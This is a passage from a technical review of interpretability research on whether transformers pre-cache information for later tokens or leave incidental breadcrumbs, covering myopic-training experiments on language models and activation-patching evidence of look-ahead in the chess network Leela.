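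In one of Rofin and colleagues' toy tasks, the first ten tokens are random and the next ten repeat the most common token of the first ten. Tracking the most common token so far doesn't help a model predict the random tokens, but the model needs it for the second half. They trained small transformers on this task with and without myopic descent, and gave some of them separate weights for the two halves, which prevents circuit sharing. Probes on the first half were worst at decoding the most common token so far when the model was trained with myopic descent and had separate weights. Allowing either pre-caching or circuit sharing improved the probes' scores.

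In a second task, the tokens in the second half are the ones that most often followed the letter A in the first half. A two-layer transformer can solve this if its first layer marks each token that comes after an A and its second layer collects the marked tokens. But the mark doesn't help predict the next token at any position, so the model can't first learn it where it is immediately useful and then apply it at other positions. Neither kind of myopic model learned the task.

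Rofin and colleagues also trained a transformer to predict legal moves in random games of Othello, a board game in which each move can change the colour of pieces on other squares. The colour of some pieces makes no difference to which moves are legal next. Probes could still decode the colours on these squares better than chance, though less well than on the squares that mattered. To find out why, the researchers repeated the training run with the same random seed and data order, and measured how far each part of the gradient moved the representation towards its final form. For the squares that didn't matter, the direct part had no clear effect (95% confidence interval −4.69 to 2.74). The interval was 0.55 to 3.05 for the pre-cached part and 2.93 to 9.91 for the shared part. Much of the information that the next prediction didn't need therefore seems to have come from shared weights in this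 network, although the result rests on a single training run.

### What the myopia gap measures

Wu and colleagues measure the value of pre-caching by comparing the best myopic model with the best model of any kind:

myopia gap = (lowest ℓ of any myopic model) − (lowest ℓ of any model)

The gap is never negative, because the models in the second term include the myopic ones. A gap of zero means a network can do just as well overall when the computation at each position is used only for that position's prediction. Wu and colleagues formalize the breadcrumbs hypothesis as the claim that the gap is small.

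A small example shows how the gap relates to what a probe can read. Position 1 receives two numbers, a and b, but can store only one number, h, from which it must predict a. Position 2 sees only h and must predict 2b. Both a and b come from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is ρ. The loss at each position is the squared error. We require h to be a weighted sum of a and b, because otherwise it could encode both numbers in its digits.

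The myopic choice is h = a, which gives position 1 a loss of zero. Position 2 can then do no better than to guess 2ρa, and its expected loss is 4(1 − ρ²). To find the best choice overall, write r_a and r_b for the correlations of h with a and with b. The total loss is

(1 − r_a²) + 4(1 − r_b²)

and its lowest possible value is

(5 − √(9 + 16ρ²)) / 2

| Correlation ρ | Stored number h | Loss at position 1 | Loss at position 2 | Total loss |
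|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a (myopic) | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 0 | b (best) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | a (myopic) | 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 0.9 | proportional to a + 4.27b (best) | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.16 |

When a and b are unrelated, the myopia gap is 4 − 1 = 3. The best model stores b instead of predicting a, because errors at position 2 count four times as much in the loss. When the correlation is 0.9, the gap falls to about 0.60. The myopic model still stores only a, but a now predicts b well.

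In this second case, a linear probe for b on the myopic model's hidden state would get an R² of 0.81, meaning that it accounts for 81% of the variation in b. Yet the model stored nothing for later use. The probe can predict b only because b is correlated with a, which the model needed for its prediction at position 1. On the best model's hidden state, the same probe would score 0.99. Both scores are high, so a researcher who saw only one of them couldn't tell which model it came from.

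The example also shows that breadcrumbs and pre-caching can both matter in the same setting. At a correlation of 0.9, the breadcrumb removes most of the loss of 4 that position 2 would have without any information. But the myopic model's total loss is still almost five times the best model's.

Rofin and colleagues found some evidence that future tokens can be readable in the language model Gemma 2 2B for reasons other than pre-caching. They trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one, and compared the features those maps relied on with the features whose removal mainly changed later predictions. The two sets tended not to match, and the maps relied more on features that mattered for the next token. Rofin and colleagues consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs. The result helps explain why probes succeed, but it doesn't measure how much the model pre-caches,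 since a pre-cached feature may help later positions in ways that a linear map can't use.

### Why a small gap can hide pre-caching

Wu and colleagues split the gap into two parts. The myopia bonus is how much better the model does at the current position when it ignores later ones, and the myopia malus is how much worse it then does at the later positions. They count the bonus as negative because it makes the gap smaller. In the example with no correlation, the bonus at position 1 is −1 and the malus at position 2 is 4, so the gap is 3. At a correlation of 0.9, the bonus is −0.13 and the malus is 0.73, so the gap is 0.60.

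The gap is the sum of a negative and a positive number, so it can be small even when both are large. Suppose we change the example so that position 2 has to predict b instead of 2b, and a and b are unrelated. Storing a gives losses of 0 and 1, storing b gives losses of 1 and 0, and every mixture of the two also gives a total of 1, so the myopia gap is zero. But ordinary training doesn't favor any of these solutions, so it could produce a model that stores only b and completely sacrifices its present prediction for the later one.

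To examine a particular trained model, Wu and colleagues define the local myopia bonus. If θ* are the trained model's weights, it is

max over θ of Σᵢ [ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*) − ℓᵢ(θ*, …, θ*, θ)]

To measure the local bonus, we keep the past hidden states as the trained model computes them, choose new weights for the present computation alone, and see how far the loss falls. In practice, Wu and colleagues train a second network that reads its past hidden states from a frozen copy of the first. In the changed example, the local bonus is 1 for the model that stores b and 0 for the model that stores a, although the gap is the same for both.

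The local bonus detects pre-caching only when pre-caching makes the current prediction worse. In a comment on janus's post, Caspar Oesterheld describes a toy model in which a single representation serves two predictions, and argues that the predictions compete only when capacity is limited. If h could hold two numbers in our example, position 1 could store both a and b. It would predict a perfectly, so the local bonus would be zero even though position 1 stored b only to help position 2.

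If a model has enough spare capacity to store both numbers, the gap is zero. Such a model still meets the definition of a myopic model, because no other choice would improve position 1's prediction. But storing b doesn't lower the loss at position 1, so a model trained by myopic descent might leave it out and do worse than the best myopic model. The difference between the two trained models would then be larger than the gap it is supposed to estimate.

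In principle, a large gap is more informative about a particular model. If a trained model reaches a lower loss than any myopic model could, it must be giving up some accuracy on present predictions to improve later ones. But the gap doesn't show where in the network this happens or which features are involved, so a feature that a probe finds in that model could still be a breadcrumb.

Wu and colleagues stress that the gap depends on both the architecture and the dataset. In the example, the gap changes when we alter the correlation between a and b, the weight on the second prediction, or how much h can hold. The gaps they estimate for language models, which are small for GPT-2 and larger for bigger models, are also specific to those networks and their training texts. The same network could have a small gap on news articles and a large one on arithmetic, where a later answer may depend on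 intermediate results that don't help predict the next symbol.

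## Do language models prepare for later tokens, or leave useful traces by accident?

In 2024, Wu and colleagues used myopic training to look for pre-caching in small transformers. They first tested an artificial task in which breadcrumbs could not help, then multiplication and ordinary text.

### A task that rewards preparation

In the artificial task, the model receives a sequence of 64 pairs of numbers. The first number in each pair, xₙ, comes from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The second, zₙ, is a switch that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. At each position the model has to output

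yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0

yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + sin(10xₙ₋₂) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1

The sine of the current number never helps with the current answer. It helps with a later answer only if the switch is on at one of the next ten positions.

Wu and colleagues trained transformers with two layers. Each layer collects information through attention, then transforms it with an MLP. The efficient method is for the first layer to compute sin(10xₙ) at every position, so that attention in the second layer only has to add up ten of these values. Each MLP then only has to handle a function of one number. Without this preparation, the second layer has to collect ten raw numbers and compute all their sines at once, which is a function of ten variables that an MLP of the same size approximates much less accurately.

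The losses measure how much the preparation matters. Wu and colleagues divided each loss by p, because the model needs the sines only when the switch is on. On this scale, a model that always outputs zero has a loss of 1.26.

| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

The myopic models did little better than always answering zero, and no better when the switch was always on. The ordinary models learned the task even when p was 0.01. At that value, the chance that a given sine is not used at any of the next ten positions is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so training rewarded computing sines that were usually unnecessary.

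Linear probes on the ordinary models found the steps of the efficient method in order. Before the first layer, the hidden state correlated only with xₙ. After the first layer, it also correlated with sin(10xₙ), but not with the sines of earlier inputs. After the second layer, it correlated with the sines of all ten earlier inputs, which shared a single direction that held their sum.

The usual objection to probes is that they may work out the property themselves. A linear probe could do so here only if sin(10x) rose or fell roughly in line with x. For a number x from this Gaussian distribution, the correlation between x and sin(bx) is approximately

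√2 · b · e^(−b²/2)

With b = 10, the correlation between x and sin(bx) is about 3 × 10⁻²¹. The sine completes a cycle every time x increases by 0.63, so a straight line fitted to x predicts almost nothing about it. The inputs are also independent of one another, so the probe cannot predict the sine from neighbouring numbers. If a linear probe can read sin(10xₙ) after the first layer, the network must have already done the nonlinear part of the computation.

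Wu and colleagues designed their task so that current and later predictions need unrelated features. This makes the evidence much cleaner than the decoding results for text, where the next word often makes the one after it easy to guess. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to pre-cache, or compute features in advance for later predictions, when its loss depends on it. But in ordinary text, current and later predictions may need many of the same features.

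### Multiplication and filler tokens

Multiplication is a less artificial case in which intermediate results could help later. Wu and colleagues trained models with the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture on ten million problems. Each digit was a separate token, the units came first, and zeros padded every number to a fixed length. The problem 62 × 34 = 2108 would appear as

2 6 0 0 * 4 3 0 0 = 8 0 1 2 0 0 0 0

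An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. The table gives the accuracy for some combinations of lengths.

| Digits in first number | Digits in second number | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 8 | 99% | 26% |
| 7 | 4 | 96% | 60% |
| 6 | 5 | 59% | 27% |
| 8 | 8 | 0% | 0% |

Both models solved the short problems and failed on the longest ones. On problems of intermediate length, the myopically trained model gave up to about three quarters fewer correct answers than the other.

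Wu and colleagues then tested whether the models used the padding. They trained new models on numbers of up to five digits, padded to a length of either five or ten. The units come first, so the extra zeros follow the digits. At those positions the model has already received the number and has only an easy prediction to make, so it could use the remaining computation for other work.

With the longer padding, the ordinary model's accuracy on pairs of five-digit numbers rose to 99%, while the myopic model's fell from 39% to 5%. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic training doesn't reward the model for working on the problem while it predicts zeros, and that the longer input makes it harder for attention to find the right digits. The longer input should be an obstacle for the ordinary model too, so its improvement suggests that it did something useful at the padded positions, though the accuracies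 don't show what it computed there.

Someone who read only the model's output would not see this kind of computation. Wu and colleagues therefore propose that myopic models might be safer or easier to interpret, since everything they compute at a position would serve the immediate prediction. Circuit sharing weakens this argument, because it lets even a myopic model compute features at positions where they are useless.

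### GPT-2 on ordinary text

For ordinary text, Wu and colleagues trained the same architecture from scratch on 4.6 million passages from MS MARCO, a reading-comprehension dataset, and cut each passage to 64 tokens. They compared four models that differ in what they can use from earlier positions.

| Model | What it receives from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Hidden states trained for present and later predictions | 3.28 |
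| Myopic | Hidden states trained only for present predictions | 3.40 |
| Local myopic | Hidden states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No access to earlier states | Nothing | 5.33 |

The loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The estimated myopia gap, the difference in loss between the myopic and ordinary models, is 0.12, which means that the myopic model typically gave the correct token a probability about 11% lower. This suggests that pre-caching brings a small benefit.

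Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one. The myopic model gets 94% of the benefit without being trained to prepare for later tokens. Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that breadcrumbs explain most of what earlier hidden states contribute.

However, the model with no access to earlier states also has no access to the earlier words. Much of the 1.93 may come simply from access to those words, which would help even if the model had computed nothing of interest at their positions. A fairer baseline would let attention reach the embeddings of earlier words (the vectors that represent them before the first layer) but none of the features computed from them. The comparison bounds how much pre-caching can contribute to the average loss, but it doesn't separate the value of breadcrumbs from that of the words themselves.

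The ordinary model's loss is only 0.02 higher than the local myopic model's. This difference is an estimate of the local myopia bonus, and it suggests that the ordinary model makes its present predictions only slightly worse to help later ones. It may still store a lot for later if it has spare capacity. The true difference could be somewhat larger, since longer training might have improved the local myopic model further. Wu and colleagues report a single loss for each model, so it is hard to judge how much of this small difference is due to chance.

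The losses at different positions are more revealing. Wu and colleagues measured them on a 100,000-token sample from PG-19, a collection of books, where the average loss was 4.67 for the ordinary model and 4.77 for the myopic one. The myopic model did better at the start of each 64-token window but quickly fell behind as the amount of preceding text grew.

Pre-caching would produce this pattern. Early positions have little prepared information to use, so a model that devotes some of its capacity to preparation does worse there and makes up for it later. If myopic training just produced a worse model, we would expect that model to do worse from the first token. The pattern also suggests that an experiment limited to 64 tokens may underestimate the benefit, because it leaves out many later positions that could have used the prepared information.

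The models were also trained on little text. At 64 tokens each, the 4.6 million passages contain at most 294 million tokens, or about 2.4 per model parameter. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20 tokens per parameter as the ratio that makes the best use of computing power. If pre-caching develops late in training, the GPT-2 experiment may have stopped too early to find much of it.

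On the other hand, myopic training may be less efficient than ordinary training for reasons unrelated to preparation. That would widen the gap and make pre-caching look more important than it is. The conclusion that GPT-2 pre-caches little on this text is therefore fairly safe from this objection, which is more serious when the gap is large.

### Does the gap grow with model size?

Wu and colleagues tested whether larger models pre-cache more, using eight language models from the Pythia family with between 14 million and 2.8 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model on ten million sequences from the Pile, a large collection of text, using ordinary training for one copy and myopic training for the other. The gap between the two copies grew with model size from the 70-million-parameter model upwards.

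Wu and colleagues conclude that small models mostly leave breadcrumbs, but that pre-caching becomes significant in larger ones. They describe the larger models as "planning for the future", and the quotation marks are theirs. But the gap measures only pre-caching. Hanna and Ameisen use a stricter definition of planning and a different test, and find that planning also grows with model size in the Qwen family.

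Both copies of each Pythia model started from a checkpoint that had already undergone ordinary training, because the dataset was too small to train the larger models from scratch. This could make the gap between the copies too small or too large. The checkpoint may already contain features that developed because they help predict later tokens, and myopic training does not directly remove them. If some of these features survive, the myopic copy still benefits from pre-caching, and the gap is too small. But the myopic copy also has to adapt to a new training signal, while the ordinary copy continues much as before. If the myopic copy hasn't finished adapting, the gap is too large.

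The training settings also changed with model size. Models of up to 160 million parameters processed 512 sequences per update, while the largest processed 64. All were trained on the same ten million sequences, so the smaller models received about 20,000 updates and the largest about 156,000. The larger models thus had more updates in which to move away from their starting checkpoints, although they also used a lower learning rate than the smallest ones. The two copies of each size had the same settings, but a difference in their training signals could have more effect over more updates.

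Differences in batch size and learning rate cannot explain the whole trend, because the 70-million and 160-million-parameter models had the same values for both, and the gap was already larger in the 160-million-parameter model. A more convincing test would be to train models of several sizes from scratch, with enough text for each and longer sequences.

An average loss may also hide the cases where preparation matters most. The 0.12 gap in GPT-2 could mean that the myopic model gave the correct token an 11% lower probability everywhere, or that it gave the correct token a tenth of the probability at about 5% of tokens and the same probability at the rest. If preparation mattered that much at only one token in a thousand, the gap would be about 0.002. A model could therefore prepare extensively in a few important situations without a noticeable gap on ordinary text.

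No one appears to have published a myopic-training experiment on a model larger than Pythia 2.8B. The trend is a reason to expect more pre-caching in today's much larger models, but it may not continue to that scale. Results from 64-token sequences are also weak evidence of how a model prepares over a long document.

### Tracing features to present and later losses

Rofin and colleagues repeated the comparison on much smaller language models, with four layers and hidden states of 128 numbers. They trained ten pairs of models on 64-token excerpts from TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. The average loss was 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training.

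The gap of 0.76 is more than six times the gap in GPT-2, although the models are far smaller. The two experiments used different versions of myopic training, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that pre-caching grows with size. Rofin and colleagues' version also makes it harder for a model to learn to use earlier tokens, which may account for part of the gap. The texts, tokenizers and training lengths differ too, so the result is not a direct replication.

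Rofin and colleagues' analysis of individual features is more informative than the size of the gap. Probes for a word's part of speech and grammatical role worked about as well on the myopic models as on the ordinary ones. They also divided up the training signal in the ordinary models and found that the loss at the same position contributed much more to these features than the losses at later positions did. The models can therefore learn simple syntax because it helps predict the next word, which makes it a good candidate for a breadcrumb.

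One feature, a word's position in the original story, behaved differently. The model had no direct information about this position because each excerpt began at a random point, but probes could still estimate it. In the middle layers, the later losses contributed more to this feature than the direct loss did, though their influence appeared only partway through training. This is one reason to be cautious about results from models trained for a short time, although the evidence comes from a single feature in very small models.

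Rofin and colleagues also trained their Othello network myopically, in a single run. Training was unstable, the myopic network performed worse than the ordinary one, and probes recovered the board from it much less well.

Following features through training requires repeating the whole training run, which is too expensive for a large model. For Gemma 2 2B, a language model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, Rofin and colleagues therefore used an approximation that needs only the finished model. They began with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a hidden state down into many features, of which only a few are active at a time. They then ablated one feature at the token where it was most active and calculated

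Q = total change in the predictions after the next token / change in the next-token prediction

The higher a feature's Q, the more it affects later predictions relative to the next one. Among 14,565 features, Q ranged from 0.002 to about 13,700. The highest value was for a feature for class and method definitions in computer code. A feature for the word "An" had a Q of 0.011, so its effect on the next token was about 90 times its total effect on the later tokens measured.

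Features related to code, mathematics or the structure of text were more common at both extremes. Rofin and colleagues suggest that pre-caching is especially important for formal tasks such as tracking a program's structure. If so, pre-caching would be easy to miss in an average over ordinary prose. Steering the model with high-Q features made it write more code and punctuation, which supports the link with formal text.

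But a high Q does not show why training produced a feature. The feature may have developed because it helped with immediate predictions in other contexts, and then appeared here because the weights are shared. The approximation also describes only the finished model and models with nearly the same weights, while the feature may have developed for a different reason early in training. The Gemma result is therefore evidence that some features mainly serve later tokens, but weaker evidence that the losses at those tokens created them.

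### Do present and later predictions compete?

Results from the local myopic model suggested that preparing for later tokens barely worsens GPT-2's prediction of the next one. Monea and colleagues tested the same question by changing the architecture, and found that preparation made next-token prediction slightly but consistently worse in models of up to 1.68 billion parameters.

In their design, the network processes two slots for each token. The first reads the token and produces hidden states that all later positions can use. The second predicts the next token, and later positions can use its hidden states only within a limited distance, usually 64 tokens. Because the first slot doesn't have to predict the next token, its hidden states can specialise in carrying information forward.

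This design lowered the loss at every model size, by 0.042 in the smallest model (53 million parameters) and by 0.068 in the largest. Monea and colleagues interpret this as evidence that prediction and preparation interfere with each other in an ordinary transformer. The larger improvement in larger models might seem to support the Pythia trend.

However, the second slot also gives the network more computation. To control for this, Monea and colleagues trained a version that has the extra slot but uses it for both prediction and long-term storage. This version improved on the ordinary transformer by 0.021 at the smallest size and 0.048 at the largest. The full design improved on this control version by a further 0.019 to 0.021 at every size. On this comparison, separating the two jobs helps, but the benefit does not grow with model size. The full design's growing advantage over the ordinary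 transformer comes from the additional computation.

Another control kept the hidden states from both slots permanently, which gave the network twice as much memory. The design with separate jobs still did better, by 0.008 at the smallest size and 0.021 at the largest. A lack of memory therefore doesn't explain its advantage. The wider gap at the largest size does make this comparison more consistent with a benefit that increases with size.

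Monea and colleagues also measured how much of each slot's training signal came from later losses. The share was larger than in an ordinary transformer for the first slot and smaller for the second. When they prevented the trained models from reading hidden states stored more than 64 tokens back, performance fell 1.4 to 2.2 times as much in the design that separated the jobs as in the one that combined them. The stored hidden states in the separated design were evidently more important for later predictions.

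Most of these results come from one training run per model, on a single collection of text. A check with three runs at 131 million parameters confirmed the advantage over all three alternatives. The models read up to 4,096 tokens at a time, so the evidence covers much longer texts than the myopic-training experiments. But the design shows only that the two jobs compete to some extent, not how much an ordinary model pre-caches or which features are involved.

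Researchers can also train a model explicitly to represent what comes later. In *LightMTP*, Czinczoll, de Melo and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to predict both the next token and their own hidden states several positions ahead. They compared these with models trained to predict several later tokens. Linear probes on the last layer generally decoded later tokens better than in models trained only to predict the next token, but next-token prediction usually became worse.

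Czinczoll and colleagues measure this trade-off as

anticipation cost = increase in next-token loss / gain in accuracy on later tokens

Some versions of LightMTP made later tokens easier to decode with almost no increase in next-token loss, while two other methods increased that loss about a hundred times as much as the best version of LightMTP did. The amount of information about later tokens in a hidden state therefore depends partly on the training objective, and ordinary training produces less of it than the network could hold.

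A probe that decodes future tokens more accurately does not necessarily show more useful preparation. In a standard transformer, attention in each layer takes its input from the layer before, so later positions cannot attend to the last layer's output. Information that exists only in that output can affect the present prediction but cannot help a later one through attention. A probe on the last layer may therefore decode future tokens that no later position can retrieve from there.

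The additional training also changes the earlier layers, whose outputs later positions can use, and this seems to help. On Countdown, an arithmetic task that Czinczoll and colleagues use to test planning, the model solved 46.4% of problems with new target numbers after ordinary training and 56.7% with the best version of LightMTP. With LightMTP, its partial solutions also more often left the target reachable. But the extra objective affects all the network's weights, so the higher accuracy does not establish that the model used the future tokens a probe can decode.

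## What is the evidence that Leela looks ahead?

A language model's hidden state may contain information about a later word because the model will use it at a later token position. Leela has no later token positions, so Jenner and colleagues could test more narrowly whether any representation of the move the player should make next turn affects the move the network selects now. They replaced hidden states, blocked individual attention weights and trained a probe, all on chess puzzles that are hard to solve by rule of thumb.

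### One board, one pass

The network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, about as many as the smallest GPT-2 model. It represents each of the 64 squares as a vector of 768 numbers. The input for a square encodes the piece on it, some general facts such as castling rights, and which other squares some type of piece could reach from it in one move.

Each layer has 24 attention heads. Each head computes its own attention weight for every pair of squares, where one square receives information from the other. The board has 64 squares, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights per head and about 1.5 million in the whole network.

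After the last layer, the network scores every possible move. Each score depends only on the final hidden states at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one where it lands (the target square). Anything the network has computed in favour of moving a knight to g6 must therefore reach g6 or the knight's current square by the end of the last layer. The network then rules out illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. A second output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss.

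A bot that runs a slightly smaller network of this kind once per board, without the full engine's search, has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. That is far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

Tree search did influence the network through training, because the network learned to match the results of searches run with an earlier model. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and Chalmers, 2024) describes a newer version of Leela trained on 500 million games that an older network had played against itself, with a search of 600 nodes (positions in the search tree) before each move. Such a search accounts for what happens several moves later, so training rewards a network for approximating those consequences in a single pass. The network could do this by looking ahead or by learning a very large number of patterns, and we can't tell which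 from the training method.

### Why Leela cannot pre-cache

Pre-caching, as Wu and colleagues define it, needs later positions that read earlier hidden states. Leela processes all its squares together and starts again from the pieces on the next turn. If h₁ is any hidden state on the first board and ℓ₃ is the loss on the board two moves later, then

∂ℓ₃/∂h₁ = 0

The gradient terms that reward pre-caching are therefore missing, and myopic training would have nothing to remove.

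The original network receives the piece positions from recent boards, but not the hidden states it computed for them. Jenner and colleagues wanted to alter boards without inventing a matching history, so they trained the network a little further until it no longer needed one. The resulting network played as well as the original, and *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also used it.

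The network could represent a later move without using it to choose the current one. It applies the same weights to every board, so a circuit that finds the move once it is the best one to play immediately may also run on the earlier board, where it has no use. Rofin and colleagues found this kind of circuit sharing in Othello. Alternatively, the network might use the representation only to estimate winning chances.

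### Puzzles that a weaker network cannot solve

In the puzzle described earlier, the knight sacrifice on g6 works because Black's pawn has to leave h7 to capture the knight. This opens the h-file, so the rook can move from d4 to h4 and check the king on h8. A simple rule that counts pieces would reject the sacrifice.

Jenner and colleagues began with 900,000 Lichess puzzles. In each, only one first move preserves the player's advantage, and the puzzle comes with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides. They then compared Leela with Little Demon 2, a much weaker network with 390,000 parameters, and kept a puzzle only if it met three conditions:

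- The weak network gave no more than 10% probability to any of the player's moves in the principal variation.
- Leela gave at least 50% to every one of those moves.
- The weak network gave at least 50% to the opponent's first reply.

The first condition removes puzzles that simple patterns can solve. Jenner and colleagues explain that they use the second because they know which continuation to look for inside the network when Leela solves a puzzle, but when it fails, it could have followed any of many wrong lines. The third makes the player's next move predictable, since that move would otherwise depend on how the opponent replied.

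About 22,500 puzzles remained, or 2.5% of the original set. Jenner and colleagues don't claim that Leela looks ahead in every position, and the effects they found are generally weaker in puzzles where the opponent's reply lands on a different square from the player's first move.

### Altering one detail of the board

Activation patching required a second version of each board that differed only slightly from the first but in which the original best move was bad. If the two boards differed in many ways, many hidden states would differ too, and patching would not show which of them mattered for the continuation.

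They generated a few hundred altered positions per puzzle by adding a pawn, removing a pawn or moving one other piece to an empty square. They kept those where Leela's probability for the original best move fell below 10% but the weak network's log odds for it fell by no more than 0.2. They also excluded positions that were much better for the player than the original, since these often contained a more attractive move, such as capturing a queen. Of the remaining positions, they chose the one that changed the weak network's probabilities least.

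In the example, the altered square is h6. It lies between h4 and the black king, so a piece there would block the rook's check two moves later. A network might easily miss this if it used a rule of thumb about the current board, but not if it calculated the continuation.

This procedure excludes only the shortcuts available to the weak network. Leela has about 280 times as many parameters and could have learned much more elaborate patterns. The patching results therefore concern whatever lets Leela outperform the weak network, which could be look-ahead or better patterns.

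### The importance of h4

Jenner and colleagues patched the hidden state at one square and one layer at a time, and measured how far this lowered the log odds of the correct first move:

log odds = log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the probability of the correct move. The same reduction in log odds has a different effect on p depending on where p starts:

| Reduction in log odds | If p was 50% | If p was 90% |
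|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37% | 84% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 67% |
| 1.88 | 13% | 58% |

In the early layers, patching had the largest effect at the altered square, h6 in the example, as expected, because the two input boards differ only there. In the last layers, the effect was largest at g6, the target square of the first move. The architecture explains this too, because the network computes the move's score partly from that square.

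The architecture doesn't explain why the hidden state at h4 became important in the middle layers. The rook will land on h4 on the third move, but h4 is neither the altered square nor part of the first move. Across all the puzzles, replacing the hidden state at the third move's target square after layer 10 lowered the log odds of the first move by an average of 1.88.

For comparison, Jenner and colleagues found the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares other than the altered square and the targets of the first and third moves. These maximum effects averaged only 0.55 in layer 10. The comparison is demanding because it sets one square chosen in advance against whichever other square mattered most.

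The comparison also makes it less likely that Leela chose the knight move only because the black king looked vulnerable. If it had, we might expect the hidden state at the king's square, or at another square beside it, to matter as much as the one at h4. Such squares are usually among the 61, and their effects were much smaller on average. But Leela could still be relying on a more specific pattern that involves h4. A commenter on Jenner and colleagues' blog post about the work argued that even a network that had merely memorised this kind of sacrifice would need to check whether the rook could use that square.

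Leela gave the correct move a probability of at least 50% on the original board and less than 10% on the altered one, so changing the whole board lowered the log odds by more than 2.2 in every puzzle. An average reduction of 1.88 from a single hidden state is therefore substantial. However, changing the board may have lowered the log odds by much more than 2.2 in many puzzles, so we can't tell from these numbers what share of the total effect passed through that square.

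Patching the squares of the opponent's move had no similar effect. Jenner and colleagues suggest that this move may be too obvious in these puzzles to need much computation, or that removing information about it doesn't make the first move look worse. For example, if the network didn't represent Black's capture on g6, White would still have a knight there. They also don't know why the information seems to be mainly at the square where a piece lands rather than the one it leaves.

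Patching produced the same general pattern in the log odds of winning, which come from the network's second output. We would expect this if both outputs draw on the same computation, since they share all 15 layers. The representation at h4 isn't used only to estimate the chances of winning, because changing it also affects the probability of the move.

### The link from h4 to g6

If the hidden state at h4 affects the choice of the knight move, information has to travel from h4 to one of the squares from which the network computes that move's score. To find the route, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one attention head at a time. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any other.

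In 29.8% of puzzles, the largest of this head's 4,096 entries was the one that carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square, which in the example is the link from h4 to g6. This transfer happens within a single pass, between two squares on the same board. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", which applies only to the order of the moves.

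They then set this one entry to zero and left everything else in the network unchanged. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

This result is more specific than the patching result because blocking one entry removes only what this head carries from h4 to g6 and leaves the hidden state at h4 intact. Patching replaces everything the network has stored at h4, including facts unrelated to the knight move. The location in the network also fits, since the third move's target matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the first move's target does after layer 12.

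But in the large majority of puzzles, blocking the entry lowered the log odds by less than 1.5. In those positions, the network may have other routes for the same information, or it may not need it. In *38.3*, an episode of the AXRP podcast, Filan (2024) asked Jenner how readers should judge the size of such effects. Jenner replied that they tend to be large where they occur but are inconsistent, with some puzzles showing no effect even after the filtering. He thought he could explain many of these cases individually, but accepted that this might not convince readers.

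### Heads that follow the moves of a piece

The network also has to work out why the rook would be useful on h4. Jenner and colleagues looked for this computation in attention heads that link squares according to how a particular piece moves. They inspected attention patterns by hand and identified 22 heads for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head, for instance, mostly links squares on the same row or column. Queens seem to have few heads of their own, perhaps because the network combines those for rooks and bishops.

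Such heads are common in newer versions of Leela too. Monroe and Chalmers found that they keep their pattern even when the piece is no longer on the board, so a head can connect h4 with the squares a rook there would attack even if there is no rook on h4. The connections are not always accurate. *Lc0's Transformer Progress (2024)*, a post by Leela's developers, describes a head that links a knight on d4 to f6, a square it cannot reach in one move, apparently because the head relies on an approximate rule.

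Jenner and colleagues tested whether the network uses these heads to work out the consequences of the third move. They blocked the information leaving that move's target square, but only in the heads for the piece that makes the move. In the example, this would mean blocking everything that the rook heads carry out of h4, except to d4, where the rook starts. The exception lets the network still represent the move from d4 to h4, while the blocking removes information about what the rook would attack from h4.

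The example only illustrates the method, because it ends in checkmate on the third move. Jenner and colleagues wanted that move to have further consequences, so the experiment used only puzzles whose principal variation continues beyond it. Most puzzles in their set also end on the third move, which is the player's second, so the experiment covers a minority of them.

The log odds of the first move fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles, far more often than with the single entry in L12H12. But this intervention is also far larger. For a rook move, it sets 63 entries to zero in each of 29 heads, or 1,827 in total.

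Two controls help rule out general damage as the explanation. Blocking information from a random square had little effect, although this is a fairly weak control because many squares don't matter much in a given position. Blocking the heads for other types of piece is a more informative control, and it also had little effect. If the network stored generally important information at h4, we would expect bishop and knight heads to carry it too. The result suggests that the first move depends specifically on what a rook could do from h4.

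This doesn't show that the network represents the rook's move as coming after Black's capture. The network would need much of the same information about rooks if it had only learned a pattern that links the knight sacrifice to a rook that can reach the h-file. These heads probably also have many uses that don't involve later moves, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge.

### Predicting the third move with a probe

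The interventions show that certain squares and connections matter, but not that the network's hidden states identify the third move. To test whether they do, Jenner and colleagues trained a probe modelled on L12H12, an attention head that computes the link between two squares from the hidden states at both.

The probe first predicts where the piece will land on the third move. Let t₁ be the target square of the first move and t₃ that of the third. For each square y on the board, the probe computes a score:

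score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁) + c

It then turns the 64 scores into probabilities:

P(t₃ = y | t₁) = exp(score(y)) / Σ_z exp(score(z))

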